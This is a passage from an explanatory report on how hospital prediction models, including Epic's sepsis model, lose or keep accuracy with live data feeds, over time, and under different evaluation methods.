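The feed also broke down on some days, and an ordinary test set contains no such days. The model produced no scores on 10 of the 356 days, and a fault in the admissions feed delayed some of the data between mid-December and February. Risks calculated from live data and from the database were closely correlated overall (0.9), but they differed by more than 50 percentage points for 46 admissions. Of these, 41 included many days when the feed had failed.

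### Live scores at other hospitals

Live data do not always reduce performance as they did in Michigan. *Prospective evaluation of data-driven models to predict daily risk of Clostridioides difficile* (Kamineni, Ötleş and colleagues, 2022) reports that the same approach at Massachusetts General Hospital had an AUROC of 0.744 on past data and 0.748 on daily live extracts. That model had only 799 inputs, which may have left fewer sources of error, but one comparison can't establish that.

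*DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) reports a silent trial at Stanford of 12 models that predict whether a blood test will come back abnormal. All 12 had a lower AUROC live than on past records. The drops ranged from 0.01 for calcium to 0.08 for sodium and averaged about 0.05. The models shared many inputs and patients, so a single fault could have lowered several scores. The paper lists changes over time, inputs unavailable live and imperfect matching of fields as possible causes, but does not separate their effects.

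In *Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals*, Sun, Depraetere and colleagues (2022) found that models of delirium, sepsis and kidney injury at three German hospitals performed almost as well on live data as on past data, on average. At discharge, the average AUROC was 0.948 on past data and 0.942 live. Records are nearly complete by then, so the scores on the day of admission are a better test. Those averaged 0.83 on both past and live data. The developers had trained the models on partial as well as complete records, which may have helped. However, one delirium model's score fell from 0.853 to 0.809. Most of the researchers worked for Dedalus, the vendor.

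More recent results are also mixed. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, a model that predicts children's length of stay was about 78% accurate in a six-month silent run in 2024, similar to its test score. *From prediction to practice* reports that the AUROC of a model that predicts missed MRI appointments fell from 0.65 to 0.61, and attributes part of the fall to a changing mix of appointments.

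*A validated, real-time prediction model for favorable outcomes in hospitalized COVID-19 patients* reports an AUROC of 0.951 on past data and 0.868 in live use. The AUPRC rose from 0.886 to 0.908, but favorable outcomes had also become more common, which can raise AUPRC even if the model is no better. Without a second database extract covering the patients scored live, nobody can tell how much of the fall in AUROC came from the live data feed.

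### When the database favours the wrong system

Data-feed shift can also change which model looks best. *Development of a machine learning model to predict intensive care unit bed* (Hunter, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026) describes two models built for a London hospital trust to forecast how many patients will need intensive care after planned surgery. The simple model used 31 routine inputs, such as age, laboratory results and the type of operation. The full model used 38, including information from booking and pre-assessment forms.

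Those forms were 85–95% complete in the database but only 45–55% complete in the live data, because staff had not yet filled in the rest. Routine measurements were about equally complete in both. The full model's AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.88 and the simple model's from 0.91 to 0.88.

The difference was clearer in the forecasts of beds needed the next day. This table gives the typical error in beds (the root mean square error) at the trust's three sites, including that of the existing system, which counts the beds staff have requested on the forms:

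| | Site A, database | Site A, live | Site B, database | Site B, live | Site C, database | Site C, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 1.10 | 1.28 | 1.01 | 1.46 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Full model | 0.98 | 1.37 | 1.01 | 1.62 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Existing system | 0.96 | 1.64 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.39 | 1.16 |

On the database, the existing system was best at every site, so the trust would have had no reason to adopt either model. On live data, the simple model was best at sites A and C, which handle 72% of the operations. The live test lasted only three weeks and covered 710 operations, 81 of them followed by intensive care, so the ranking could change with more data. The share of patients needing intensive care had also fallen, from 16.5% to 11.4%. But the forms' completeness differed far too much to be due to chance.

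### New tests, impossible values and lost connections

A live feed can also change while a model is running. *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes CHARTwatch, which warns staff at a Toronto hospital when a patient on the general medicine ward may die or need intensive care. During its silent run, the hospital switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a protein released by damaged heart muscle, and the team had to rescale the test results. The team also removed medications and nurses' notes from the model because the database connections were unreliable, but dropping them did not affect its performance.

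The records also contained impossible values, including a body temperature of 6,932 °C. The team's software replaced any value outside the normal range of the training data with the nearest limit, which changed that temperature to 38.3 °C. This works well for isolated typing errors but could hide a change of units. If a new troponin test reported the same amount as a number 1,000 times larger, most patients could be given the upper limit, and the model would keep producing risk estimates without an error message.

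CHARTwatch was offline for 52.5 of its first 14,016 hours: 20 for planned work, such as database upgrades and server updates, and the rest because of unexpected faults. When an hourly extract failed, the model could use data up to three hours old. Its AUROC was 0.79 in the silent run and 0.76 over the first 19 months of use. This drop was fairly small, but the silent run used the live system, so its score already reflected many of the feed's faults. These faults also need monitoring after launch, because *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) reports that missing and late inputs accompanied declining performance in four deployed systems.

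## How fast do models lose accuracy after launch?

A model can work well in its first months and get worse later, even if nobody alters it and the data feed never breaks. Hospitals keep changing how they treat and test patients and record information about them, while the model still applies the patterns in its training data.

| What changes | Example | Type of shift |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Better surgical care lets more patients with the same risk factors survive | Concept drift |
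| Referral | A heart centre starts receiving older patients | Covariate shift |
| Test ordering | Nurses record blood pressure more often, so fewer values are missing | Covariate shift, plus concept drift if a missing value used to suggest that the patient was well |
| Coding | Staff start giving the sepsis code to milder cases | Label drift (definition change) |
| Epidemics | COVID-19 fills wards with patients who have a fever but no bacterial infection | Several at once |

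Some of these changes take years and others happen overnight, so there is little reason to expect a steady decline. How much a model appears to decline also depends on the metric, because its predicted risks can become badly wrong while its AUROC stays the same.

### Wrong risks in the right order

Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict which heart surgery patients will die, and its predictions are exactly right at launch. Ten years later, better care has halved every patient's risk. The model still gives the old risks, so each one is now twice as high as it should be. The table shows the results for 1,000 patients in each period:

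| Risk group | Patients | Predicted risk | Deaths at launch | Deaths ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 600 | 2% | 12 | 6 |
| Medium | 300 | 6% | 18 | 9 |
| High | 100 | 20% | 20 | 10 |
| All | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 25 |

The model still ranks the groups in the right order, and the AUROC is 0.73 in both periods. But the ratio of observed to expected deaths has fallen from 1.0 to 0.5. If the hospital plans intensive care for everyone with a predicted risk of at least 5%, it will include the 300 medium-risk patients in both periods, although their real risk is now only 3%.

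### Heart surgery and kidney injury

The logistic EuroSCORE, an equation that estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, overestimated deaths by a growing margin in records of 317,292 operations in England and Wales between April 2001 and March 2011. Patients' average age rose from 64.6 to 67.2 over that period, and their average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, but the actual death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%.

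Over the decade, the original EuroSCORE's ratio of observed to expected deaths fell from 0.76 to 0.37, while its AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85. The score already overestimated risk at the start, so only the drop from 0.76 counts as decay during that period. By the end, a hospital with twice the average death rate for its mix of patients could still have appeared to do better than expected. The newer version, EuroSCORE II, has also overestimated deaths after every major type of heart operation in the Netherlands.

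*Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) found the same pattern in US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. It compared seven types of regression and machine-learning model for predicting two outcomes, kidney injury that began in hospital and death within 30 days of admission. *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017) describes the kidney models, which were trained on 2003 admissions and followed for nine years. All the models continued to rank patients well, but their calibration got worse.

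The models overestimated risk more as the outcomes became rarer. The kidney models also drifted differently from one another when the relationships between their inputs and kidney injury changed, so rarer outcomes were not the only cause of the drift.

Davis found that random forests (large collections of decision trees) and neural networks lost less calibration than most of the regressions. But when researchers compared models on 28,761 heart operations, a retrained logistic regression had the least calibration drift. Choosing a more complex type of model therefore doesn't reliably prevent decay.

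### When performance drops suddenly

In 2008, Beth Israel Deaconess replaced the record system in its intensive care units, and the item number for heart rate changed from 211 to 220045. A model that used these item numbers as inputs would have lost the patient's heart rate and received an input it had not been trained on.

In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) obtained the real admission years for 21,877 intensive care stays between 2001 and 2012. The public version of the data hides these years, so researchers had usually split the patients at random. The team trained four types of model to predict death in intensive care from the first 24 hours of data. For each test year from 2003, they retrained the models on all earlier years. They did this once with 181 raw items and again after grouping the items into 68 clinical measurements.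 For example, two codes for heart rate became one input.

| Model | Average AUROC, raw items | Average AUROC, grouped items | Largest drop, raw items | Largest drop, grouped items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Neural network (LSTM) | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Neural network (GRU-D) | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

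The drops are measured from the first test year to the worst later one. Annual retraining did not prevent them, because the models had seen few or no examples of the new codes when the system changed. Most models did not recover quickly. GRU-D, which has a built-in way of handling missing values, began to recover once it had about two years of new data.

With grouped inputs, the AUROC of the logistic regression never fell more than 0.01 below its first-year score. Most of the loss with raw inputs therefore came from the change of codes, and much less from a decade of changes in medicine. Testing on a random split of patients hid most of this loss. The random forest with raw inputs scored 0.82 on a random split but averaged 0.76 on future years.

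An epidemic can also change a model's behaviour within weeks. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts from Epic's sepsis model around the time of the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases:

| | Three weeks before the first case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
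| Patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so they had fewer of the less ill patients. Even if none of the missing patients would have set off alerts, the same 953 alerts would have come from only 14% of the remaining patients. The share rose to 21%, so more patients were setting off alerts as well. The University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses reported that there were too many. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their study shows that the workload grew but not whether the model became less accurate.

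Accuracy can also drop suddenly when a hospital uses a model on more kinds of patients. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, examined a model of suicide risk at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. During its first year, about one in 19 flagged patients had suicidal thoughts or attempted suicide within 30 days (a PPV of about 5%). In February 2021, after the hospital extended the model to a much broader population, the rate was one in 136 (0.7%). Among the original type of patient, the rate was still one in 22, so very little of the fall came from the model's age.

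### Four systems that nobody changed

A more recent study, Kopanitsa, published in July 2026, followed four systems in live use for 18 to 24 months at one large healthcare organisation. System A predicted transfer to intensive care, B predicted sepsis, C supported diagnosis in specialist clinics, and D used CT and MRI scans to predict adverse outcomes within 30 days. Each system made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions. Their inputs, parameters and alarm thresholds stayed the same throughout.

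Each cell gives the result before launch, in the first six months of use and after that:

| System | AUROC | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 → 0.81 → 0.78 | 1.01 → 0.88 → 0.71 | 0.02 → −0.18 → −0.36 |
| B | 0.80 → 0.79 → 0.75 | 0.99 → 0.86 → 0.69 | 0.01 → −0.21 → −0.41 |
| C | 0.84 → 0.83 → 0.82 | 1.02 → 0.93 → 0.85 | −0.01 → −0.09 → −0.17 |
| D | 0.86 → 0.83 → 0.79 | 1.03 → 0.95 → 0.89 | 0.00 → −0.08 → −0.19 |

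The falling slopes mean the predictions became too extreme. With a slope of 0.71, if system A gave one patient ten times the odds of another, the real odds would differ only about fivefold. The negative intercepts suggest the predicted risks were also too high on average.

Unlike in the EuroSCORE case, where deaths became much rarer, the share of patients with the outcome stayed between 8.7% and 9.1% in system A and varied little in the other three. A falling event rate therefore can't explain most of the drift.

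Kopanitsa concludes that calibration worsened earlier and more consistently than ranking. This is clear for systems A and B, whose AUROCs fell by only 0.01 in the first six months while their calibration slopes fell by 0.13. It is less clear for system D, whose AUROC fell by 0.03 in the same period while the 95% interval for its slope, 0.88 to 1.02, still included the ideal value of 1. A hospital that checked only calibration might have been slow to notice the problem in D.

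The first drop in each row may not be decay. The pre-launch scores came from validation data, and differences between those data and the live feed could explain part of the drop. The average slope was already 0.08 lower over the first three months than before launch. The later drops are better evidence of decay because they compare two figures from live use. After the first six months, the slope fell by a further 0.17 in A and B, 0.08 in C and 0.06 in D.

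### Missing data and changing patients

Kopanitsa also tested which changes accompanied the falling slopes. The figures below are standardised coefficients, so −0.42 means that when missing inputs were one standard deviation more common, the calibration slope tended to be 0.42 standard deviations lower.

| Change | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More missing inputs | −0.42 | −0.38 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
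| Later data | −0.35 | −0.27 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| Changes in which inputs were available | −0.22 | −0.34 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Changes in how common the outcome was | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Changes in patient demographics | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

No demographic coefficient was statistically distinguishable from zero. In a combined analysis that left out one system at a time, the measures of missing, late and unavailable data explained an additional 21% to 28% of the variation in slope, compared with 5% to 7% for the measures of patient mix. In systems A and B, the missing inputs were mainly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished staff notes.

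A hospital can measure missing and late inputs straight away, whereas confirmed outcomes took up to two weeks for system B and up to eight for C. This makes the link useful as a warning, even though missing data may not have caused the decay. A busier ward could both delay data entry and change which patients doctors send to intensive care. Two trends over the same two years can also correlate without being connected, although the combined analysis allowed for a general trend over time. Staff who acted on the systems' warnings may also have prevented some of the predicted events, which would make the predicted risks look too high.

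All four systems belonged to the same organisation, and Kopanitsa does not name them, so other hospitals can't tell whether they use the same products. The study excluded systems whose owners had retrained them or changed their thresholds. Its results therefore apply to models left unchanged for up to two years, and hospitals that maintain their models may see less decay.

### Studies that found little decay

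Cabanillas Silva and colleagues found that their six models at two German hospitals were much more stable. Between the first test year, 2018 or 2019, and 2021, no model's AUROC fell by more than 0.014. None of the differences between years was statistically significant, even during the pandemic.

The alert rate was less stable. At one hospital, the sepsis model flagged 11.9% of patients in 2018 and 17.2% in 2021. Sepsis was equally common in both years, so nearly all the additional alerts must have been false. The increase began before COVID-19, and the researchers think it probably came from the growing number of observations in each patient's record. At the other hospital, the model's alert rate stayed close to 13%.

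Davis and colleagues also followed LACE+, a model developed in Ontario to predict hospital readmission within 30 days, which Vanderbilt had recalibrated for its own patients. The ratio of observed to expected readmissions showed no trend for two and a half years from January 2018, but it may have declined in the final year of the study, which ended in March 2022. A lower ratio could mean that the model had become less accurate or that the hospital had become better at preventing readmissions.

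Guan and colleagues describe a third example, which used 1.83 million discharge records from Maryland. Four models that predicted death in hospital remained useful for more than a year, but their performance gradually declined over the two and a half years of the study.

One likely reason performance held steady at Vanderbilt and the German hospitals is that staff had already entered most of the data. LACE+ runs at discharge, and researchers assessed the German models at the end of each stay. Systems A and B had to make predictions during care, when vital signs and test results could still be missing. Ötles and colleagues also found no decline over a year in how well their model ranked patients when they compared two sets of completed records.

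Calibrating all three hospitals' models to their own patients probably helped too. The choice of outcome also matters. The German kidney injury models, whose labels came from laboratory criteria, kept their calibration better than the models that relied on discharge codes.

Completed records do not protect a model from every kind of change, as EuroSCORE and the VA kidney models show. The VA recalibrates another mortality model every year to account for changes in diagnosis, coding, treatment and outcomes, according to *Risk-Adjusting Mortality in the Nationwide Veterans Affairs Healthcare System*, so we can't tell from its results how quickly it would have lost accuracy without recalibration.

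### Is there a typical rate?

The rate of decay can vary widely even for the same patients and outcome. Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, predicted suicide attempts at Mass General Brigham from records covering 2005 to 2021. They compared old models with newly trained ones on the same year's patients and calculated:

ageing loss = (new model's AUROC − old model's AUROC) / (new model's AUROC − 0.5)

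The loss is the gap between the new and old models' scores, divided by the new model's margin over chance. If chance is 0.50, a new model scores 0.80 and an old one scores 0.77, the loss is 0.03/0.30, or 10%.

| Training method | Average AUROC when new | Loss after 2 years | Loss after 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all years so far | 0.800 | 5.1% | 12.1% |
| TransGLM, which borrows from similar earlier years | 0.794 | 6.5% | 18.0% |
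| ADAPT, which guards against a range of plausible future changes | 0.815 | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| Maximin, which guards against the worst mix of past years | 0.730 | 3.5% | 5.2% |

Maximin lost the least over eight years, but it started with the lowest score. On these averages, it would still be the worst at ranking patients at the end of that period, with an AUROC of about 0.72. Choosing a model therefore requires looking at its starting performance as well as its rate of decay. ADAPT is the team's own method, and its advantage needs testing on other outcomes.

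The same model can also lose accuracy at a different rate at another hospital. When Xiong and colleagues tested the models on patients at Duke University's hospitals, TransGLM's eight-year loss was 24.8% instead of 18.0%, while maximin's was 1.8%.

These studies' results vary too much to give a general rate of decay, so a hospital can't use them to predict when its own model will become unreliable. EuroSCORE kept its ranking ability for a decade while its predicted risks became far too high. The Boston random forest's AUROC fell by up to 0.29 after a change of record system, while the AUROCs of Kopanitsa's four systems fell by between 0.02 and 0.07 within two years. Calibration often worsens before ranking does, but not always, as system D showed.

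## What did hospitals find when they checked a widely used sepsis model?

Outside evaluations of the Epic Sepsis Model have reported AUROCs from just below 0.5 to above 0.9. Much of this variation comes from which of a patient's many risk scores the researchers counted, though differences between the model's two versions and between hospitals' patients also contribute. Epic's record software calculates a new score between 0 and 100 for each patient every 15 or 20 minutes, and it can alert staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen.

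### Version 1 at ten hospitals

Epic built version 1 of its sepsis model, a logistic regression, from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The company reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83. By 2021, about 170 customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, were using it.

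That year, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of them with sepsis, and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 (67%) of those with sepsis, according to the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute's *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* gives the PPV as 12%, so staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

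In 2023, Lyons and colleagues reported on more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals in one network. Patel and colleagues later obtained the figures for each hospital:

| Hospital | Patients with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| B | 12.1% | 0.56 |
| A | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| E | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| D | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| F | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| H | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| G | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| I | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| C | 4.0% | 0.72 |

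The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses, according to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. One possible reason is that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in very sick patients. But the link between the sepsis rate and the AUROC depends mostly on hospitals A and B, and is weak among the other seven.

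Patel and colleagues pooled these nine results with two from Michigan and got an AUROC of 0.65. The 95% interval, 0.61 to 0.70, is for the average across sites, so it doesn't show the range a single hospital should expect. The two Michigan studies cover overlapping periods at the same hospital, so the pooled figure probably counts some patients twice.

The meta-analysis also covered Epic's other models, and several of them held up much better:

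| What the model predicts | Epic's AUROC | Outside AUROC | Outside studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |
| Sepsis (version 1) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 3 |

Some of the larger gaps may come from testing a model on patients whose outcomes are harder to predict. Two of the three end-of-life studies included only people with cancer and found AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.73. The third covered 215,731 people aged 65 or over and found 0.82, much closer to Epic's figure but still below it.

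### Why was version 1's score so much lower than Epic's?

Singh gave two reasons in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently. It had also set the start of sepsis at the time a doctor acted, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict which cases doctors recognised and when. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the US public health agency. Singh considered Epic's definition of sepsis less useful to hospitals and patients, but did not think Epic had made an error in its analysis.

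The model's inputs also included antibiotic orders, so a high score could reflect a doctor's existing suspicion of sepsis instead of giving an early warning. Training on only three health systems may have contributed too, since they can't represent the patients and working habits of hundreds of hospitals.

These studies did not score the same patients under both Epic's definition and Michigan's, so they can't show how much each cause contributed.

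Epic disputed the Michigan findings. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold and skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* reports that Epic also objected that the team had defined sepsis differently from Epic and failed to acknowledge two earlier studies of the model.

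The objection about the threshold is weak, because a different threshold would have left the AUROC at 0.63, and the hospital itself chose the one in the study from within Epic's suggested range. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed at least as many cases of sepsis, and probably more.

The 183 patients whom the model flagged and who had not received timely antibiotics made up 7% of the sepsis cases. The researchers had presented this same result as a failing. The model flagged about 6,900 stays in all, so staff would have had to check about 38 patients to find each of the 183. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long a check takes and how much the patient gains from earlier treatment.

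Epic's point about tuning is more persuasive, and the company built local retraining into its next version.

### Version 2, retrained at each hospital

Epic began work on version 2 in February 2021 and released it in August 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). Epic replaced its old definition of sepsis with Sepsis-3. The new model consists of many small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors of those before it. Hospitals can retrain it on their own records, and Epic recommends using at least 35,000 encounters.

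*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Each health system had retrained the model before switching it on, and the study used the scores it produced in live use. Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites of its own.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
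|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Sepsis rate after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

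This time, the model mostly performed as well as it had in Epic's tests, or better. Only Michigan's AUROC was below the company's range, and two of the others were above it. The model did best at Emory and MetroHealth, where most sepsis began in the emergency department. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model detects infections acquired outside hospital more easily than those that develop during a long and complicated stay.

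Hospitals with similar AUROCs can still need different thresholds. Michigan's and Oregon's AUROCs differed by only 0.03, but to catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to set its threshold at 14, while Oregon could set it at 29. With Oregon's threshold, Michigan would have caught fewer cases.

The 60% figure also excludes some patients. Version 2's scores are unreliable in the first hour unless the patient has had a complete blood count, a common laboratory test, so Epic advises ignoring them. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. Counting them as missed lowers sensitivity from 60% to 54% at Emory and 42% at Michigan. A prediction would have helped few of these patients, because they had sepsis almost as soon as they arrived. But a hospital shouldn't expect the model to give advance warning of 60% of all its sepsis cases.

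Version 1 ran silently on the same patients, with AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and PPVs of 7% to 14%. Version 2 did better at every site, but every site had retrained it, so the improvement may have come from the new design, the retraining or both. At one of these sites, version 1 reached a higher AUROC than at any of Lyons and colleagues' nine hospitals. One likely reason is that Wong and colleagues included emergency visits, and many of those patients were well enough to go home within hours.

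When Patel and colleagues published their meta-analysis in 2026, Epic replied that most of the included studies had tested first-generation models. A spokesperson quoted in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* pointed instead to the results from these four health systems. It is fair to distinguish between the versions, but the older results still matter to hospitals that have not upgraded. In August 2025, 95 organisations were using version 2 and more than 100 were using version 1.

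### Counting stays or counting scores

A patient who spends a day in hospital can receive almost 100 risk scores. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI methods, notes that researchers usually turn these scores into one measure of performance by judging each hospital stay as a whole.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, measured how much this choice matters. They used 31,951 stays, including emergency visits, at three hospitals near Boston, where version 2 was running silently. The hospitals had not retrained it. The team analysed the results in two ways, with an alert threshold of 25:

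| | Counting stays | Counting scores |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| PPV | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts per true alert | 6 | 24 |

To count stays, Tuttle and colleagues gave each stay one score. This was the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began or, if the patient didn't develop sepsis, the highest score of the whole stay. To count scores, they took the highest score from the past two hours at each hour of the stay and checked whether sepsis began within the next eight hours.

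Suppose three patients each receive one score an hour:

| Patient | Scores above the threshold | Result when counting stays | Result when counting scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A develops sepsis after 16 hours | 3 of the first 8, 2 of the last 8 | 1 true positive | 2 true positives, 6 false negatives, 3 false positives, 5 true negatives |
| B goes home after 4 hours | None | 1 true negative | 4 true negatives |
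| C goes home after 30 hours | 10 | 1 false positive | 10 false positives, 20 true negatives |

When we count by stay, the model catches the only case of sepsis, and half of the stays it flags are sepsis cases. When we count by score, its sensitivity is 2/8, or 25%, and its PPV is 2/15, or 13%. Patient A's three early alarms don't affect the count by stay, which also treats patient C's ten alarms as one. One patient can set off many false alerts, so the 24 false alerts per true one at the Boston hospitals don't represent 24 different patients.

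The AUROC falls for related reasons. When researchers count stays, a single high score shortly before sepsis is enough to rank a patient as high-risk, even if every other score was low. Patients with more scores also have more chances of a high one. Version 2 produces 32 scores in eight hours, while the median stay without sepsis was 4.7 hours, long enough for about 19. If the scores were random numbers, a patient with 32 would have a higher maximum than a patient with 19 in 32/(32 + 19), or 63%, of cases, so a useless model would appear to rank patients better than chance. Real scores change gradually, so the effect is smaller, and it reverses when the patient without sepsis stays for days.

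Tuttle and colleagues' second method also compares patients at the same point in their stay. This makes the task harder, because 72% of the sepsis cases began in the first 12 hours. A model whose only input is the time since admission could give every patient a high score at first and a lower one later. Its AUROC would be above 0.5 if researchers pooled the scores from all hours, but exactly 0.5 if they compared only patients who arrived the same number of hours ago, because those patients would all have the same score.

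This may partly explain why Wong and colleagues found higher AUROCs when they counted scores. They reported one AUROC per site for all scores together, and these ranged from 0.75 to 0.85 for predicting sepsis within 12 hours. Their sites had also retrained the model, unlike the Boston hospitals, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from counting scores.

Both studies found that alerts would be a heavy burden on staff. In Wong and colleagues' data, staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 scores above the threshold for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Over the whole stay, the figure fell to between 4 and 8, because a warning given two days early then counted as correct. A longer time limit may suit a hospital that uses the model to choose patients for closer watching, but it is less useful to a nurse deciding whether to call a doctor now.

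Hospitals often mute further alerts for several hours after the first. Wong and colleagues calculated that muting for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones would still be false. When Tuttle and colleagues added the same rule to their analysis, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53. They suggest that early alerts silenced later ones that would have come closer to the onset of sepsis. Their method may be too strict, since it counts an alert nine hours before sepsis as false even if it would have led a nurse to watch the patient more closely.

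### Predictions made before treatment began

A warning is also of little use if the doctor has already started treating the patient. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested version 1 on 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They gave each stay its highest score up to a cut-off, then moved the cut-off earlier:

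| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first AUROC is higher than any Epic reported, and the last is slightly worse than chance. The first two differ by more than Epic's figures differ from Michigan's, so a difference in timing alone could have produced a disagreement of that size.

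The team counted an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign of treatment. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. The AUROC fell to 0.53 when the team used only predictions made before the blood culture was ordered, but was almost unchanged, at 0.61, when it used only those made before fluids were ordered. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspects that some of the model's inputs reflect doctors' belief that a patient may have sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

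Reliance on doctors' actions explains only part of the drop. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, age and other background information, but not doctors' orders. When they moved the cut-off from the sepsis criteria to the first sign of treatment, its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while version 1's fell by 0.15, from 0.62 to 0.47. As a rough estimate, 0.09 of version 1's drop came from having to predict earlier with less information, and the other 0.06 from its greater dependence on what doctors had done.

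Using each patient's highest score may also have made both models look worse. Patients without sepsis had far more chances of a high score because they stayed for a median of 86 hours, whereas those with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5 hours.

Evidence on whether version 1 led to faster treatment is mixed. Kamran and colleagues cite a study that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics. But Epic's director of nursing informatics told Siwicki, in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, that emergency patients with sepsis in a randomised study at MetroHealth received antibiotics almost an hour sooner when staff could see the model's warnings. MetroHealth had assigned a team of doctors and pharmacists to respond to the warnings. A model with a modest AUROC may still help if its warnings lead staff to look at patients sooner.

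Version 2 depends much less on doctors having acted first. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, its AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03, to between 0.80 and 0.90. In the cases it caught, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first of these orders, depending on the site. This is better evidence of a useful early warning than the overall AUROC, although Dutta and colleagues found that the length of the warning varies substantially with the definition of sepsis.

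### Sepsis Watch at a second health system

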